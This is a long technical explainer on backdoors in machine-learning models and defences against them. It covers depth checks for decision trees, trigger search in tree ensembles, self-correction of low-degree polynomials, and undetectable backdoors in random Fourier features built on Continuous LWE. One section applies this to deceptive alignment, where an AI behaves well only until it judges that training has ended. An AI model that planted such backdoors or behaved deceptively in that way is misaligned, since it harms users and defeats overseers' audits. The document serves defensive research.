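### Deep leaves in a decision tree

A decision tree tests one condition at a time, and each result determines the next test, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Each leaf amounts to a rule, such as "approve if income is over $50,000 and there are no missed payments". A tree with 1,000 leaves is a list of 1,000 rules, no two of which apply to the same applicant.

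An auditor can read a decision tree's rules directly. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that finding the smallest change to an applicant's data that would reverse a decision takes time proportional to the size of the tree. The auditor works out how far the applicant is from satisfying each rule with the opposite outcome, and takes the shortest distance.

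Elaborate triggers also tend to require very large trees. Snoogle can single out one 60-bit application with a chain of 60 questions, which adds at most 60 leaves. But the checksum from the first section, which gave every customer a trigger, would require a tree that is far too large. To determine whether the number of non-negative values in a group of 40 is odd or even, a tree must check all 40, which takes 2⁴⁰ leaves.

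The auditor can't tell from reading the rules which ones an honest tree would have contained. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem with a simple run-time check for trees with yes/no inputs. The auditor counts the different inputs that the tree tests on the path to the leaf, which is the leaf's depth, and flags the application if the count is too high.

Suppose every combination of answers is equally likely, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the honest tree f and the backdoored tree f* disagree on at most a fraction 2⁻⁶⁰ of applications. The trigger x*, on which they disagree, reaches a leaf at depth a in f and a leaf at depth b in f*. Any application that matches x* on every answer checked along these two paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. The paths check at most a + b answers, so at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all applications match x* on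 all of them. This fraction cannot exceed 2⁻⁶⁰, so a + b is at least 60, and at least one of the two leaves has a depth of 30 or more.

The deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. At most 2⁻³⁰ of all applications reach any given leaf at depth 30 or more, so fewer than one in a million would reach any of 1,000 such leaves. Since x* is a random application, it almost certainly reached a shallower leaf in the honest tree. The auditor can therefore flag every application that reaches depth 30, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and the same chance of missing the trigger. If Snoogle could choose x*, it could look for an input that already reaches a deep leaf in the honest tree, and the argument would fail.

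This check takes no longer than evaluating the tree and needs no examples, so it is much faster than any learning algorithm. But it only works for very rare triggers. For a tree with s leaves and confidence 1 − δ, the proof requires ε to be below δ²/s². With 1,000 leaves and 99% confidence, that limit is one in ten billion.

### What the uniform distribution is doing

The argument relies on uniform inputs, for which deep leaves are rarely reached. Real applications aren't uniformly distributed, and many can reach the same deep leaf. A sensible tree might first test for 40 unusual problems, such as bankruptcy or identity theft, and refuse the applicant if it finds one. Most applicants would have none of these problems and reach a leaf at depth 40, so the check would flag most applicants.

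The auditor could instead measure how many applicants reach each leaf. This fixes the argument if the inputs are independent, but not if they are correlated. Suppose the honest tree refuses applicants under 20 and approves everyone else. Snoogle's tree first approves anyone who has spent at least 30 years in their current job, then treats everyone else as the honest tree does. The two trees differ only on applicants under 20 with at least 30 years in the job, and no such applicants exist. But a form with these entries reaches a shallow leaf in both trees, and plenty of real applicants reach each of those leaves. The game excludes this trigger because a random draw would never produce it, but a customer who lies on the form could use it.

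Relearning would be an alternative, but it may take too long for arbitrary distributions. Servedio describes an algorithm by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler that learns trees with s leaves and n yes/no inputs in time n^O(log s). For 1,000 leaves and 100 inputs, the bound on its running time is about 10³⁶ steps per example. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, proves that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if learning with errors (LWE), a standard problem in lattice cryptography, cannot be solved in about 2^(n^0.51) steps, where n is now the number of unknowns. LWE involves linear equations that contain small random errors.

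Vardi's proof uses decision trees that decrypt messages. Each input is an encrypted bit, written out as a set of long tables, and the secret key determines which few table entries the tree reads. An auditor who has the tree can therefore work out the key from which entries it reads, even though no one can learn to decrypt from examples alone.

When inputs are uniform, however, Christiano and colleagues point out that relearning the tree is an efficient defense, in addition to the depth check. Efficient algorithms exist for learners who can choose their own inputs, and an auditor who has the tree can try any input. Learning efficiently from random examples alone is still an open problem, although *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) describes an algorithm that comes close to polynomial time.

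### Forests and boosted trees

A single tree is usually not accurate enough, so practitioners combine many. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, while boosting adds up the outputs of trees that are each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. These models are common in finance and other fields that use tabular data.

The depth check fails when trees are added together. Sixty trees that each test one condition can compute the AND of all 60 conditions. The trigger is then as rare as one input in 2⁶⁰, but every leaf has a depth of 1.

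It also makes trigger search hard. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes/no values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂". For a list of 13 clauses, it builds 13 trees, each testing the three variables in one clause. A tree returns 1 if its clause is true and −13 if it is false. If all the clauses are true, the outputs add up to 13, but a single false clause brings the total down to −1 or less. Finding an input with a positive score is therefore the same as solving 3-SAT.

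Such an ensemble can even hide a trigger with cryptographic strength. Any computation, including the hash check from the first section, can be translated into a list of clauses if the input has extra fields for the intermediate results. Snoogle can fill in these fields because it knows the secret application. To find an input with a positive score, an auditor would have to invert the hash. A real hash function would need hundreds of thousands of these small trees. An auditor could understand any one of them at a glance, but so many would look very odd in a loan model.

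Detecting a hidden behavior at run time can be feasible even when searching for its trigger is not. A decision tree of depth k, which reaches its output after at most k yes/no questions, is a polynomial of degree at most k in its inputs. A classifier that sums such trees is therefore a linear classifier over products of up to k inputs. Linear classifiers can be learned efficiently, so for any fixed k these sums of trees can be too, and the relearning defense applies to them. But the computation required grows quickly with depth. With 100 inputs, there are 166,751 products for k = 3 and about 1.3 billion for k = 6.

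NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and current tools can check many real ensembles. They usually translate the model into a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes/no variable for each distinct question, a variable for each leaf, and constraints that keep them consistent. A standard solver then either finds an input with the unwanted behavior or proves that none exists. Chen and colleagues instead look for a set of leaves, one from each tree, that a single input can reach. Their method can stop early with a guaranteed bound instead of an exact answer, which is enough if the bound rules out a reversal. It was hundreds of times faster than the mixed-integer approach and gave tight bounds for boosted ensembles of hundreds of deep trees.

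*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports experiments in which exact checks took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and the time grew exponentially with model size. Checks on random forests took about ten times as long as checks on boosted trees.

Those checks start from a given input, but a search for hidden behavior has to cover the whole input space. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) search the whole space for glitches, which are narrow ranges where the output jumps and then jumps back as one input rises. For example, an admissions model has a glitch if it rejects grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts 8.65. Deciding whether an ensemble contains a glitch above a given size is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Still, their tool could handle most models with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 in about an hour and a half.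 Finding the largest glitch was harder, and the search reached its 5,000-second limit on 5 of 15 models.

Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined. In a breast cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and recovered within a tiny range of one measurement, and three oncologists confirmed this was an anomaly. Nobody had planted these glitches. Chandra and colleagues suspect most arise where training data are scarce. A narrow spike in a boosted model is therefore a reason to fix the model, but not much evidence of sabotage.

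It also matters how much of the input space a problem affects. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, divide the input space into regions where the output is constant. They then count the regions where changing certain chosen inputs, such as the cents in the requested amount, can shift the output by more than a set margin. They tested their tool on 3,194 problems, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. The count is approximate, with a certified error. It isn't a probability, because some regions contain far more real applicants than others.

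### A formula with ordinary-looking gates

Christiano and colleagues call the depth check "mechanistic" because it examines how the model arrives at its answer instead of comparing the answer with a prediction. They looked for a similar check for Boolean formulas, which combine yes/no inputs through AND and OR gates. An obvious candidate would flag any input that produces, at some gate, a combination of values that random inputs rarely produce.

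Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The honest function is xₙ₋₁ AND xₙ. The backdoored formula keeps a running value t, which starts as x₁. For each k from 2 to n − 1, it replaces t with

(t OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ,

and the final value of t is the output. If xₙ is 1, each step simply sets t to xₖ, so the output is xₙ₋₁, as it should be. If xₙ is 0, each step sets t to t AND xₖ, so the output is 1 only if x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ are all 1. The honest function returns 0 whenever xₙ is 0. The two functions therefore disagree on exactly one input, (1, …, 1, 0).

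On this trigger, t stays at 1 at every step. This would be very rare for a random input with xₙ = 0, but half of all inputs have xₙ = 1, and for those t is often 1. Every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. An auditor would have to consider t and xₙ together over many steps to see anything unusual.

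The same function can be written as (x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁). In this version the first bracket equals 1 on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the check would easily catch the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense might begin by rewriting the formula, but they have no general way to do this. It is an open question whether polynomial-size formulas, or equivalently logarithmic-depth circuits, are efficiently defendable.

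### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Part of the motivation for this work is deceptive alignment, described in the first section, in which an AI system behaves well only while it thinks it is in training. In the analogy, D is the distribution of training inputs, f is a system that would cooperate everywhere, f* is the deceptive system, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating.

The condition on ε carries over to neural networks fairly well. A neural network's VC dimension d is similar to its number of parameters, and the Alignment Research Center assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to that number. If the deceptive system misbehaved on many more than one in d training inputs, it would misbehave often enough for training to correct it. Deception that survives training should therefore be rare enough for an auditor with unlimited time to detect, at least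 if the rest of the analogy holds. For a network with a billion parameters, the proven guarantee is better than guessing only if ε is below about one in 30 billion, but learning in practice tends to work much better than such bounds suggest.

The analogy fails because a deceptive system's triggers are not drawn at random. They are signs that training is over, which are almost by definition unlike the inputs in D. A relearned copy that is right on 99.5% of training inputs could be wrong on every trigger.

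The copies could also acquire the original's fault, and a majority vote among them would then select the bad behavior. Choosing a more "normal" function close to the suspect one might not help either. The Alignment Research Center worries that many ways of selecting for normal functions would also select for deception, because reasoning about goals and consequences is a very general strategy.

Christiano and colleagues think mechanistic checks are more promising here. If an auditor could recognize the computation a system uses to conclude that training is over, they could watch for it without training anything. But few such checks exist so far.

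The center also proposes changing the game to resemble training more closely. One version would require f to be learned from a dataset. Another would let Snoogle choose the trigger, as long as it satisfies some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. A third would limit how much computation Snoogle can use, and a fourth would give the auditor a record of how Snoogle computed f*, much as a developer can keep a record of a training run.

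## Low-degree polynomials and functions close to them

In the run-time game, Snoogle needs two functions from the same class that disagree on very few inputs. Some classes contain no such pair. For example, any two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. Low-degree polynomials have a weaker version of this property and can express far more functions.

A polynomial over n bits is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of inputs. Powers are unnecessary because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Its degree is the number of inputs in the longest product with a nonzero coefficient, so 2x₁x₂x₃ − x₄ + 1 has degree 3.

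### Why a rare exception doesn't fit

Two different polynomials of degree at most d disagree on at least a fraction 2^−d of all inputs. To prove this for d = 3, let p be the difference between the two polynomials. Pick one of the longest products in p, say x₁x₂x₃, and fix all the other inputs arbitrarily, which leaves a polynomial in x₁, x₂ and x₃ alone. The coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ doesn't change, because only a longer product could add to it, and p has none.

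The remaining polynomial therefore has at least one nonzero coefficient. If we set the inputs in its shortest nonzero term to 1 and the rest of x₁, x₂ and x₃ to 0, every other term vanishes, so p is not zero there. Thus, however the other inputs are fixed, at least one of the eight settings of x₁, x₂ and x₃ produces a disagreement, which means that at least one in eight of all inputs does. If the longest product has fewer than three inputs, the same argument gives a larger share.

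In *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube*, Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2024) trace the bound to a standard lemma about the zeros of polynomials and note that it also holds in modular arithmetic. Different parity functions disagree so often because they have degree 1 in arithmetic modulo 2. The bound can't be improved, because the product x₁x₂…x_d is nonzero only when all d inputs are 1.

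Suppose the correct answers form a polynomial of degree 3 and Snoogle delivers a different polynomial of degree 3. Each random test reveals the difference with a probability of at least 1/8, so 100 tests all miss it with a probability of at most (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. If the correct answers are noisy, Snoogle might be able to treat an eighth of all applicants differently without being detected, but it still can't confine the change to a single applicant.

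For d = 40 the guaranteed share is about one in 1.1 trillion. The bank would need more than three trillion applications with known outcomes to rule out a difference with 95% confidence, so the guarantee is useless in practice. A network whose layers multiply pairs of values can easily reach degrees this high, since each layer can double the degree and six layers can reach 64.

Under the bound, any nonzero difference also counts as a disagreement, however small. A nonzero low-degree polynomial can't be exactly zero on almost every input, but it can be negligible on almost every input and huge on one. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 values, each +1 or −1. The cube of their sum, divided by a billion, is a polynomial of degree 3. On a typical input the sum is around ±100, so the polynomial is around ±0.001, and a bank that allows for rounding would ignore it. When every value is +1, the polynomial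 equals 1,000.

Most classifiers also turn a score into a decision, which breaks the guarantee. If the bank approves whenever a polynomial is at least zero, even a degree-1 polynomial can make an exception for a single input, because the AND of 60 answers is a linear threshold. Compared with an honest model that refuses everyone, this model gives a different score on practically every input but a different decision on only one. The bank can still use the 2^−d bound if it sees the scores. If it sees only the decisions, it can use the bound only if the decisions, written as 0 and 1, themselves form a low-degree polynomial, as they do for shallow decision trees.

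### Exact degree and average degree

A second notion of low degree is much more common in learning theory, and it allows rare exceptions. It comes from Fourier analysis. Code each input as +1 or −1. For every set S of inputs, let χ_S(x) be the product of the inputs in S, which is a parity function in this coding. Any function f on n such inputs has exactly one expansion

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets. The coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. If f also takes only the values +1 and −1, then f̂(S) is the share of inputs on which f agrees with χ_S minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, a fact known as Parseval's identity, so each square is a share of the function's total "weight".

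The exact degree of a function f is the size of the largest set with a nonzero Fourier coefficient. f is Fourier-concentrated on low degree if the large sets have little total weight, even if their coefficients are nonzero. The low-degree part of the expansion then approximates f with a small mean squared error, though it may be completely wrong on a small fraction of inputs.

A function with a single exception can have the highest possible degree and still be very close to a constant. Let f be +1 (refuse) everywhere except on one secret input a, where it is −1 (approve). Its Fourier expansion has a coefficient of 1 − 2^(1−n) for the empty set and ±2^(1−n) for every other set. For n = 60, the exact degree is therefore 60, but all the nonempty sets together have a weight of only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the constant function "refuse" is an excellent approximation on average.

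A third definition requires the approximation to be good on every input. *A Brief Introduction to Quantum Query Complexity* (2025) shows that approximating OR this way takes a polynomial of degree at least proportional to √n. The same is true of AND, because swapping 0 and 1 turns one into the other. The polynomial must be accurate even on the one input where the function's value differs from its value on all the others, which concentration doesn't guarantee.

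### Constant-depth circuits

The best-known concentration theorem concerns circuits of AND and OR gates. Each gate may have any number of inputs, some of them negated, but the number of layers is constant. Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, proved that if such a circuit has M gates and depth d, the sets with more than t inputs have a total weight of at most

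2M · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20).

The proof fixes most of the inputs at random. A wide AND gate then almost certainly receives a 0 and so outputs 0, and Håstad's switching lemma shows that the rest of the circuit usually becomes a low-degree function. Linial and his coauthors then show that the original circuit can't have much high-degree weight if it rarely has high degree after most of its inputs are randomly fixed.

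This leads directly to a learning algorithm. The learner estimates the coefficient of every small set by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over random labeled examples, adds up the estimated terms and predicts the sign of the total. With n inputs, the running time is n raised to a power of log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

The original bound is very loose for small models. With depth 2 and 1,000 gates, it guarantees only that 99% of the weight is on sets of up to about 124,000 inputs. *Criticality of AC0 formulae* (2022) gives a sharper bound for formulas, in which the required degree grows in proportion to the logarithm of the desired accuracy instead of a power of that logarithm.

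Snoogle can still hide a behavior despite concentration. A single AND gate, which is a depth-1 circuit, can output 1 on just one of the 2ⁿ inputs. This is consistent with the theorem because the exception has almost no weight. The learned copy omits the exception for the same reason, so the relearning defense from the previous section still works in principle if the inputs are uniform.

The time required is a serious obstacle. *On the Pauli Spectrum of QAC0* (2023) recalls that, under a strong enough cryptographic assumption, nobody can learn these circuits substantially faster, even by choosing the inputs. *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) partly relaxes the restriction to uniform inputs by extending the learning algorithm to networks of correlated yes/no inputs in which each input is linked directly to a bounded number of others.

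The correlations must be weak, though. For one standard model where each input has up to four links, the theorem applies only if a link makes two otherwise balanced answers agree at most about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Income and taxes on a loan application are much more closely related.

### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

An auditor can also use the structure of low-degree functions to repair a model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 work on mitigation starts from an old technique called self-correction. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the auditor picks a random u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P again to add the two results, which cancels out u.

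All three calls are correct about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. If the user repeats this 1,000 times with fresh values of u and takes the most common result, the probability of an error is below one in 100 billion. The user does not learn which inputs P gets wrong.

This version relies on the errors being random. Snoogle could instead corrupt every addition whose correct result is x + y. Only one addition in n has that result, but the last call always does. A method that works against Snoogle must make queries that are each uniformly random on their own. For a function of the form f(x) = cx modulo a prime, the user can pick u uniformly at random and compute f(x + u) − f(u), which makes both queries uniformly random. If Snoogle chooses which 15% of inputs to corrupt, both answers are still correct at least 70% of the time.

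The idea extends to polynomials of higher degree. Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describe the method for arithmetic modulo a large prime:

1. To find the correct value at x*, choose a random direction b and consider the line of points x* + tb.
2. Query the model at t = 1, 2, …, d + 1. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own.
3. Along the line, a polynomial of degree d in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree d in t alone, and d + 1 values determine it.
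4. Compute its value at t = 0, which is the answer at x*.

For degree 2, the answer is 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3), where p(t) is the model's output at step t. If the model is wrong on at most one input in 3(d + 1), all the queries return correct values at least two-thirds of the time, so a majority vote over many lines gives the correct answer with high probability. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) states a stronger version that tolerates errors on a quarter of all inputs, whatever the degree, if the prime is large enough. To make the recovered answer wrong at even one x*, Snoogle would have to corrupt the model's outputs on a large share of all inputs, and ordinary testing would reveal that.

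With yes/no inputs and ordinary arithmetic, this line can't be used, because a point such as x* + 2b is no longer a row of bits. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) gives another way to correct degree-1 polynomials, using roughly log n queries. Amireddy and colleagues then extended this to every fixed degree d, using roughly (log n)^d queries.

Their method works as long as the model differs from a degree-d polynomial on somewhat less than 2^−(d+1) of inputs, or one in 16 for degree 3. Two different degree-d polynomials can disagree on as few as 2^−d of inputs, so once the error rate reaches half of that, two polynomials could fit the model equally well. They also show how to produce a short list of candidates for error rates approaching 2^−d. For real-valued polynomials, the number of queries must grow even for degree 1.

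### Cleaning a whole model

The global mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed bits and that the true labels are close to a "τ-heavy" function h, meaning that each Fourier coefficient of h is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. It mainly uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all the large Fourier coefficients of a function by querying it.

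The algorithm groups the sets S by which of the first k coordinates they contain. It estimates each group's total weight by querying pairs of inputs that share their last n − k coordinates but have independent random values in the first k. It then discards groups with too little weight, splits the rest by the next coordinate, and repeats until each group contains a single set. Because the weights add up to at most 1, no more than about 4/τ² groups can remain after any stage. Being able to choose inputs matters a lot here because random examples would hardly ever contain the necessary pairs.

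The user runs this algorithm on Snoogle's model but keeps only the list of sets. The user then estimates each set's coefficient from trusted labeled examples and adds up the resulting terms to get the clean model. Snoogle can therefore influence the clean model only through the list.

Snoogle can't change the list either, as long as its model has a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)². The model's coefficients then differ from those of h by at most τ/3. In absolute value, every coefficient that is zero in h is at most τ/3 in the model, and every other one is at least 2τ/3, so a cutoff in between recovers exactly the sets whose coefficients in h are nonzero. Every model this accurate therefore leads to the same list and, apart from differences due to random sampling, the same clean model. A backdoor that affects one input in 2⁶⁰ shifts each coefficient by far too little to change the list.

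The method can take much less computation than training. For yes/no functions of degree 10 with 1,024 inputs, a learner that estimates every coefficient from random examples would have to consider about 3 × 10²³ sets of inputs, while Goldreich–Levin returns a list of at most about a million.

However, the accuracy requirement is severe. The nonzero coefficients of such functions can be as small as τ = 1/512, and for yes/no labels the permitted error rate is then (τ/12)², or about one in 38 million. Just confirming that a model meets this limit would take over 100 million labeled examples. For degree 3 the limit is about one error in 2,300, but few people would expect a loan model to predict defaults even that accurately.

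Goldwasser and colleagues explain why their technique can't tolerate much more error. If the permitted squared error were τ², Snoogle could delete one coefficient of size τ from its model. The list would then lack that coefficient's set, and the supposedly clean model would depend on which coefficient Snoogle deleted.

### Cleaning single answers for real-valued inputs

The local methods correct one answer at a time. The simplest assumes that the true labels are close to a linear function h and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region, such as a ball. Computing f(u) + f(x* − u) doesn't work here, because x* − u is not uniformly distributed and may lie outside the region.

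Instead, the method picks a random point x in the region and a second point x′ on the line from x* through x, so that each is uniformly distributed on its own. In a ball of 20 dimensions, less than a millionth of the volume lies within half a radius of the center, but a point picked evenly along a radius would land there half the time. Snoogle could exploit this by corrupting the center, so the method favors points far from x*. It then draws a straight line through the model's answers at x and x′ and reads off the value at x*. It repeats this and takes the median of the values.

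This takes no labeled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. But the two points are usually far from x* and close to each other, so small errors in the model's answers grow as the line extends back to x*. If the model is usually within δ/(20n) of the true labels, the corrected answer is within δ of h(x*) at every x*. For a house-price model with 100 inputs, a typical error of $10 could grow to $20,000.

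Snoogle can also choose where in this range the answer falls. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this if the noise in the true labels is benign, meaning no adversary controls it. Their improved method uses some trusted labels to estimate and subtract the bias Snoogle introduced. The corrected answers are right on average at every input, and for large n the error grows by a factor of only about n^0.9.

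For polynomials of degree d, the method queries d + 1 points on the line and fits a polynomial through them. It tolerates a model that is badly wrong on up to one input in 20d, but it can amplify the model's other errors by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d, where n is the number of input variables. This factor is about 41 million for 10 variables and degree 2. For 100 variables and degree 3, it is 1.5 × 10¹⁵, which is close to the precision limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

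Some of this growth is unavoidable if the corrected answer must match the true function. On a ball of radius 1, the polynomial (1 − x₁² − … − xₙ²)^(d/2), with d even, equals 1 at the center. For n = 10,000 and d = 4, it is below 0.0001 on all but about one input in 10²¹. If Snoogle delivers a model that always returns 0, no realistic number of queries or examples would show whether the true function is zero or this polynomial, even though the correct answer at the center is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

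In general, errors must grow by a factor of at least about n^(d/4). The method's guarantee is far above this lower bound. For 100 inputs and degree 4, the lower bound is roughly 100, while the guarantee allows a factor of 10²¹.

### An assumption about the task instead of the model

These mitigation methods never restrict the form of Snoogle's model. It can be a huge neural network or a program containing the hash check from the first section, because the user only queries it. The restriction applies to the true labels, which Snoogle doesn't control. This is nearly the reverse of the run-time game of Christiano and colleagues:

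| | Run-time game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| What must be simple | The honest and the backdoored model | The true labels |
| Who chooses the input distribution | Snoogle | Nature |
| Who chooses the trigger | Chance | Snoogle |
| Access to the model | Full description | Queries only |
| Trusted labels | None | Some methods need them |
| Result | A verdict on one input | A clean answer or a clean model |

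The auditor in the run-time game must also work out what one particular honest function would have returned, while a mitigator only has to give an accurate answer that is free of Snoogle's influence.

A third option is to assume something about how the backdoor got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* assumes that it came from poisoned training examples. In the paper's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the text. Both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a lattice problem. However, reconstructing the rule is a separate task from removing the behavior.

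A bank must generally accept the assumption about the true labels without verifying it. Goldwasser and colleagues point to an existing test for the linear case, but that test also needs assumptions. If loan outcomes were almost linear in 100 inputs, the bank could probably train its own linear model on several hundred past loans and inspect the weights. Mitigation is more useful when the task has enough structure for correction but training is still resource-intensive, as with functions of degree log n.

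Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a task in which every true label is an independent coin toss. Querying the model at one input then reveals nothing about any other, so mitigation requires about as much data as learning from scratch. They also use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman that queries give no real advantage to a learner that must succeed for every distribution of inputs, because it could answer its own queries from random examples. A mitigator that uses fewer resources than training must therefore know something about the inputs, such as that they are uniform.

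Both results concern users who can only query the model. Users who can read its weights might be able to do more. Vafa and colleagues also leave open what mathematical structure mitigation requires, and whether natural language has any useful form of the property that lets a user replace one question with several random ones.

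## Networks of random cosine features

Access to a model's weights doesn't always help an auditor, even when the only trained part is linear. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 for random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007.

The method starts by drawing m random directions g₁, …, g_m. Each direction is a list of n independent numbers, one per input, from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Each direction also gets a random shift bᵢ between 0 and 1. The network then turns an input x into m features:

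φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Any standard procedure can then train a linear classifier on these features. The bank approves a loan if w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x) is positive. Training sets the weights wᵢ but never changes the directions.

Each feature is a wave across the input space in an arbitrary direction unrelated to credit, but many features together measure how similar two inputs are. Statisticians call such a similarity measure a kernel. Averaged over all random draws, the product φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′) is ½exp(−2π²r²), where r is the distance between x and x′. This is 82% of its maximum at a distance of 0.1 and below 1% at 0.5. The classifier can therefore treat nearby applications alike and distant ones independently, which lets it follow curved boundaries that a linear model of the raw inputs would miss. Working with kernels directly is slow for large datasets, while random features need only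 ordinary linear training.

### One vector that reverses every cosine

Snoogle follows this procedure except when it draws the directions. It first chooses a secret vector k, the key, and then draws directions for which gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. A customer who wants a different decision submits x + k instead of x. This adds 2π times a half-integer inside each cosine. That is an odd multiple of π, so every cosine changes sign. The total score therefore changes sign too, whatever the weights are, and a refusal becomes an approval.

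The key changes only d of the n inputs and has length 2√d. The theorem allows d to be any fixed root of n, such as √n. With 10,000 inputs, for example, the key could change 100 of them and have length 20.

Because gᵢ·k is not exactly a half-integer, the cosines don't reverse perfectly. If each product is within one millionth of a half-integer, and the network has 20,000 features and a weight vector of length 1, the error in the reversed score is below 0.001. The proof assumes that no valid input scores this close to zero, but it otherwise holds for any data and any efficient method of training the linear layer.

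The key can be written as k = 20s, where s has length 1. In an honest network, gᵢ·s is an ordinary draw from a bell curve. In Snoogle's network it is always close to an odd multiple of 1/40, so the directions lie in thin parallel layers 0.05 apart. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland et al., 2026) gives an exact method for sampling from it. The method picks a layer with a probability that follows the bell curve, adds a little noise to the position within it, and draws the components perpendicular to s in the usual way.

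Anyone who knows s can see the layers by computing gᵢ·s for each direction, but without s the usual statistics are almost useless. Some backdoor detectors look for directions with unusual variance in the data, but here the variance along s differs from 1 by less than one part in 10³⁰⁰⁰.

Guessing s doesn't work either, because the guess must be almost exact. An error of two degrees reduces the contrast between the layers and the gaps to less than one ten-thousandth of its full value. Even an auditor who knew which 100 inputs the key changes would need more than 10¹⁴⁰ guesses to come within two degrees of every possible s.

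### Continuous Learning With Errors

These calculations rule out only the most obvious searches. To rule out all efficient ones, Goldwasser and colleagues use a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Continuous LWE*. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d standard normal numbers. In one case,

z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1),

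where s is a secret vector of length 1, e is normal noise with standard deviation β, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. In the other case, z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. The solver must say which case it is.

For example, if γ = 20 and y·s = 0.7312, then γ(y·s) = 14.624. The "mod 1" step removes the integer part, 14, so the solver receives a z of about 0.624. Without that step, z would be a noisy linear function of y, and ordinary regression would recover s. The theorem requires γ to be at least 2√d and at most polynomial in d, while β can shrink as fast as one over any fixed polynomial in d.

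The proof turns a CLWE problem into a network:

1. Keep only those vectors y whose z is very close to ½. If the pairs contain a secret, γ(y·s) is close to a half-integer for each of these, so they form pancakes. If z is unrelated to y, they are still ordinary normal vectors.
2. Lengthen each vector from d to n entries by inserting ordinary normal numbers. The original entries keep the same random positions in every vector.
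3. Use the results as the directions of a network, and train the linear layer honestly.

This produces Snoogle's network in the first case and an honest one in the second. Any efficient auditor who could tell the two networks apart could therefore solve CLWE. Giving the auditor the training data doesn't help, because the data are the same in both cases.

The difficulty depends heavily on γ. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) shows that for a small fixed amount of noise, a solver can tell the cases apart by fitting a polynomial whose degree is proportional to γ². If γ stayed constant as d grew, this would take polynomial time and the backdoor would be detectable. But with γ = 20 and d = 100, a polynomial of degree γ² = 400 has more than 10¹⁰⁷ coefficients. The paper also notes that, for suitably related γ and d, no method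 can be much faster if ordinary learning with errors (LWE) is as hard as cryptographers believe.

Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give efficient quantum algorithms that solve two standard problems on every lattice. One is to estimate the length of the lattice's shortest vector to within a polynomial factor, and the other is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are nearly as short as possible. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore need to assume only that at least one of these problems is hard for quantum computers in the worst case.

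This argument converts a CLWE solver into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, so its conclusion that CLWE is hard depends on those problems being hard even for quantum computers. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) removed that requirement by reducing LWE directly to CLWE. Earlier work had already connected LWE to worst-case lattice problems without using a quantum computer. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), cryptographers have since used Gaussian pancakes to build public-key encryption.

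The proof's protection depends on d, the number of inputs the key changes, not on n. Snoogle could make its trigger less conspicuous by changing only 10 of the 10,000 inputs, but the proof would then rest on a ten-dimensional problem, which is far too small to be secure.

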